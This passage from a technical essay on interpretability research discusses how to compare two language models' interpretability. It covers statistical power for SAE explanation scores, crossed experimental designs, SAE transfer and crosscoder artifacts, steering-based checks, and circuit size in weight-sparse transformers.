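$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.15^2}{100}} \approx 0.021$$

Sampling alone would produce a gap of up to 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.04, in 95% of comparisons between equally good models, so a smaller gap cannot be distinguished from noise.

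That calculation treats each SAE as fixed, but training it again with another random seed would give other latents and a slightly different average. If these averages have a standard deviation of 0.02 (an assumed value), the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.15^2}{100} + 0.02^2\right)} \approx 0.035$$

and the limit rises to about 0.07. By that standard, the gap of 0.05 in median fuzzing score between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would not count. Even a true gap of 0.07 would exceed the limit only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gap would have to be about 0.10.

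Scoring more latents helps less than training more SAEs:

| SAEs per model | Latents scored per SAE | Smallest gap outside the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.055 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.040 |

Simulation scores vary more. Braun and colleagues report intervals from about 200 latents per SAE, which imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.28 across latents. With 100 latents and one SAE per model, the limit would be nearly 0.10.

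### A crossed design

Now suppose the researchers vary everything that might affect the gap, in every combination. They train each model with three random seeds, and for each trained model they train SAEs with three seeds, three dictionary sizes and three values of L0:

$$2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 162 \text{ SAEs}$$

Two explainers then describe latents from each SAE. The researchers repeat everything on a randomised twin of each trained model, for a total of 324 SAEs and 648 average scores.

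For GPT-2 small, reasonable dictionary sizes might be 15, 30 and 60 times the width. Braun and colleagues found that going from 60 to 100 times did not noticeably improve the trade-off between L0 and added loss. A TopK limit could fix L0 at 40, 80 and 160, so that both models get exactly the same values.

Each part of the design tests a different explanation for a gap:

- **Training seeds** show whether B leads because of its objective or because one training run happened to turn out well.
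- **SAE seeds** do the same for luck in training the autoencoder.
- **Dictionary sizes** show whether B leads only because a particular size suits it, for instance because A has more features and needs a larger dictionary.
- **Values of L0** show whether the order reverses between sparse and less sparse codes. They also let the researchers compare the models at equal added loss by reading between the measured points.
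- **Explainers** show whether one language model happens to be better at describing the kind of latent that B has.
- **Randomised twins** show whether the gap needs learned structure at all. If B's twins lead A's by as much as B leads A, the scale of the weights could be the cause.

Because pipeline choices can affect scores more than the SAE design does, both models should go through the same pipeline, with several draws of passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also lists what to report: the corpus, how the passages were sampled, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

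The number of SAEs makes the design look more powerful than it is. Each model has 81 SAEs, but they come from only three training runs. Suppose the runs also differ with a standard deviation of 0.02. At one dictionary size and L0, with 100 latents per SAE, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.02^2}{3} + \frac{0.02^2}{9} + \frac{0.15^2}{900}\right)} \approx 0.020$$

About two thirds of the variance comes from the training runs. With so few runs, the multiplier should be about 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the limit is 0.056.

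A simpler calculation leads to the same worry. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the objectives made no difference, all three runs of one model would score higher than all three of the other in 2 of those 20, or 10% of the time. With four runs per model, this falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%. Four training runs per model with two SAE seeds each would need only 144 SAEs and would lower the limit to about 0.046. This seems a better use of the same effort, though it requires training two more language models.

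A small laboratory could run the original design. Braun and colleagues report that training an end-to-end SAE on 800,000 sequences took about 23 hours on one A100 GPU, and that ordinary SAEs train 2 to 3.5 times faster. They also found that half as many sequences were enough for ordinary SAEs, so training one would take three to six hours. Training all 324 on a single GPU would take six to eleven weeks.

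Ranking B higher would be justified if it led by more than the limit at all nine combinations of dictionary size and L0, with both explainers. The lead should also persist at equal added loss and among latents that don't just detect single tokens, and it should be absent between the randomised twins. If B led at an L0 of 40 but trailed at 160, averaging the two scores would hide that reversal, which would be the most useful result.

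A fair comparison would also need more than one kind of explanation score. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap between two SAE designs in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

### One SAE for two models

If models A and B have separately trained SAEs, their scores might differ because of the autoencoders rather than the models. Researchers can avoid this by applying a single SAE to both models, but only if the models use the same directions to represent the same concepts. This is most likely when one model is a modified copy of the other.

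*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a post from a course on AI safety, tests this on two pairs of models. One pair is Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The other is Gemma-2b and a version fine-tuned first for chat and then for Python. In each case, the SAE had been trained only on the base model:

| | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma-2b, base | Gemma-2b, Python |
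|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Added loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| Dead latents | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

The SAE works on both versions of Mistral but fails completely on the fine-tuned Gemma. Its explained variance there is −10.27, which means its error is about 11 times that of always predicting the average activation. The fine-tuned Gemma would still look far better than the base model if we compared only their dead-latent rates. Almost half of the dictionary's latents went from dead to active because the activations had moved, and these latents fired only weakly.

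The average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' activations predicted which SAE would transfer. It was 0.96 for Mistral, whose SAE transferred, and 0.67 for Gemma, whose SAE did not. Two pairs of models aren't enough to establish a threshold, but the check takes only a forward pass through each model.

Even the Mistral result doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model less interpretable. Explained variance fell from 0.68 to 0.58, but the SAE was trained on the base model's activations, which gives the base model an advantage. A fairer test would also include an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model and apply both SAEs to both models. If each model scored best with its own SAE, and by the same margin, the difference would be due to how well each SAE fits each model.

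*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) provides part of such a test by comparing an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B with one trained on a pruned version of the model. To prune it, the researchers removed the half of the attention and feed-forward weights that had the least influence on typical text. On the pruned model's residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one explained 88.3%, but the new one increased the model's loss more, by 0.17 nats compared with 0.11. The original SAE therefore transfers well, and which SAE is better depends on the measure. The researchers evaluated all their SAEs on the pruned model, so their results don't show whether pruning made Gemma easier or harder to decompose.

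A shared SAE would not work for models A and B if their training started from different random weights. Suppose B were a copy of A with the 768 entries of its residual stream reordered and all the weights rearranged to match. B would compute the same outputs in the same way and be just as interpretable, but an SAE trained on A would fail on B because the directions it learned from A would not match B's.

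### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a separate direction for each model. It is an SAE that reads the activations of both models on the same token and produces a single code $f$, from which it reconstructs each model's activation:

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + b^B$$

If latent $j$ matters to both models, both of its directions have substantial length. If $d_j^A$ has near-zero length, the latent seems to belong only to B.

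Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that a latent can appear specific to one model because of the crosscoder's sparsity penalty. For a latent with activation $f_j$ and directions $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ in models A and B, the usual penalty is $f_j(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|)$. If a concept exists in both models with directions of length 1, the penalty is $2f_j$ whether the crosscoder learns one shared latent or a separate latent for each model. It may therefore learn two model-specific latents for a concept the models share, which the paper calls latent decoupling. The penalty can also shrink a direction to zero when the concept is weaker in that model but still present, which the paper calls complete shrinkage.

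To detect both errors, they take a latent that seems to exist only in the chat version of a model and find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ is the base model's activation on text $x_i$. The ratio of $\beta^{\text{base}}$ to the same quantity for the chat model is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

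An ordinary crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were spurious. Minder and colleagues largely fixed the problem by replacing the sparsity penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. Representing a shared concept with a separate latent for each model then uses two of that limited number instead of one, so training discourages it.

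The artefacts also affect explanation scores. In the ordinary crosscoder, the supposedly chat-only latents most affected by the artefacts had clearly lower detection scores than the genuine ones. Someone who compared the average score of each model's own latents could conclude that chat training had made the model harder to interpret, when the crosscoder's loss had caused the lower scores.

A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK can still miss much of the difference between two models. When Minder and colleagues added all the crosscoder's chat latents to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, the output moved 59% of the way towards the chat model's own. Replacing only the crosscoder's error term did slightly better over full responses, so the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the difference between the models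 as the chat latents did.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a crosscoder variant for models with narrow fine-tuning, gives another reason not to count model-specific latents. It reports finding, in each of its ten test models, a latent that causes the behaviour introduced by fine-tuning, but in most of them only the top-ranked candidate had any systematic effect. It describes this result as a false-positive rate of 0%, but it counts a failure only when a method finds no causal latent at all. The figure therefore measures misses and gives little information about how many candidates were false.

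A crosscoder can't show whether a shared concept is easier to describe in one model than in the other. Each shared latent has one firing pattern, computed from both models together, so it gets one description and one explanation score for both. A crosscoder can show which concepts the models share and how well one code reconstructs each model's activations.

Crosscoders can be used on models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains them on pairs such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, after matching the two models' tokens and scaling their activations to the same typical length. Without the scaling, the model with larger activations would dominate the training loss.

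Some pairs of models are still too different for a crosscoder. It needs both models to process the same token in the same context, which an ordinary model and a diffusion model with half of its text masked do not. A crosscoder also has no purpose if the two models share few latents, because it becomes two SAEs splitting one dictionary and one L0. For A and B, which process identical text, a crosscoder would usefully supplement separate SAEs.

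### Testing the latents by steering

All of these designs could precisely measure differences in scores that have little to do with understanding the models. One outside check is to test whether the model with higher explanation scores is also easier to control through its latents.

The 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained allow a rough version of this check. The overall rank agreement of 0.30 between AutoInterp and steering has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, but the agreement depended strongly on L0:

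| L0 | Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

The last column assumes no ties. Each row covers 15 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and three subject models. Of the 105 pairs in a row, 75 compare SAEs on different models, so these figures are more relevant to ranking models than the overall 0.30. From these figures, explanation scores appear to be a better guide to steering when few latents are active, which is a reason to include a low L0 in the crossed design.

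The evidence is thin, though, because the 75 pairs involve only three models. If one of them happened to have both clearer latents and better steering, that alone would put many pairs in the expected order. Agreement within single models also varied, from 0.22 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 on Qwen 2.5 3B.

This steering test would need changes for models A and B. A language-model judge gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Models of GPT-2's size, without instruction training, would often fail to follow the instruction for reasons unrelated to their latents. It would be fairer to rate ordinary continuations only on the concept and fluency, using the same list of concepts for both models.

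### Circuit size

Another check is how much of a model is needed to perform a simple task, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. It needs neither an SAE nor an explanation, and unlike the scores so far, it addresses the third sense of "interpretable", whether someone can trace a computation from input to output.

In one study, researchers trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand. They also wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and they removed nodes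 by fixing them at their average values. The remaining nodes form a circuit, whose edges are the nonzero weights between them. The measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges across all tasks.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine edges. In it, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

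Part of the factor of 16 may come from how the measure counts edges. The procedure removes only whole nodes, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. If ten neurons read from 20 channels in a dense model, the circuit has 200 edges, even if most of those weights are negligible. If only one weight in ten were nonzero, the same nodes would have about 20 edges. Counting nodes as well, or removing weights individually in both models, would show how much of the difference remains. The problem would be smaller for A and B, because both have dense weights.

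Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that compact circuits don't fully capture what people mean by interpretability, so they also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. In one, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit or a high explanation score.

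A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, unlike in dense models.

For A and B, the researchers could choose 20 tasks that both models perform well and compare the circuits at the same task loss. This avoids the choice between L0 and added loss, but a pruning method, like an SAE, might work better on one model than on the other. The number of tasks also limits how small a difference the researchers could detect. If the two objectives made no difference, one model or the other would have the smaller circuit on at least 15 of the 20 tasks about 4% of the time, so a lead on 14 or fewer would not be convincing.
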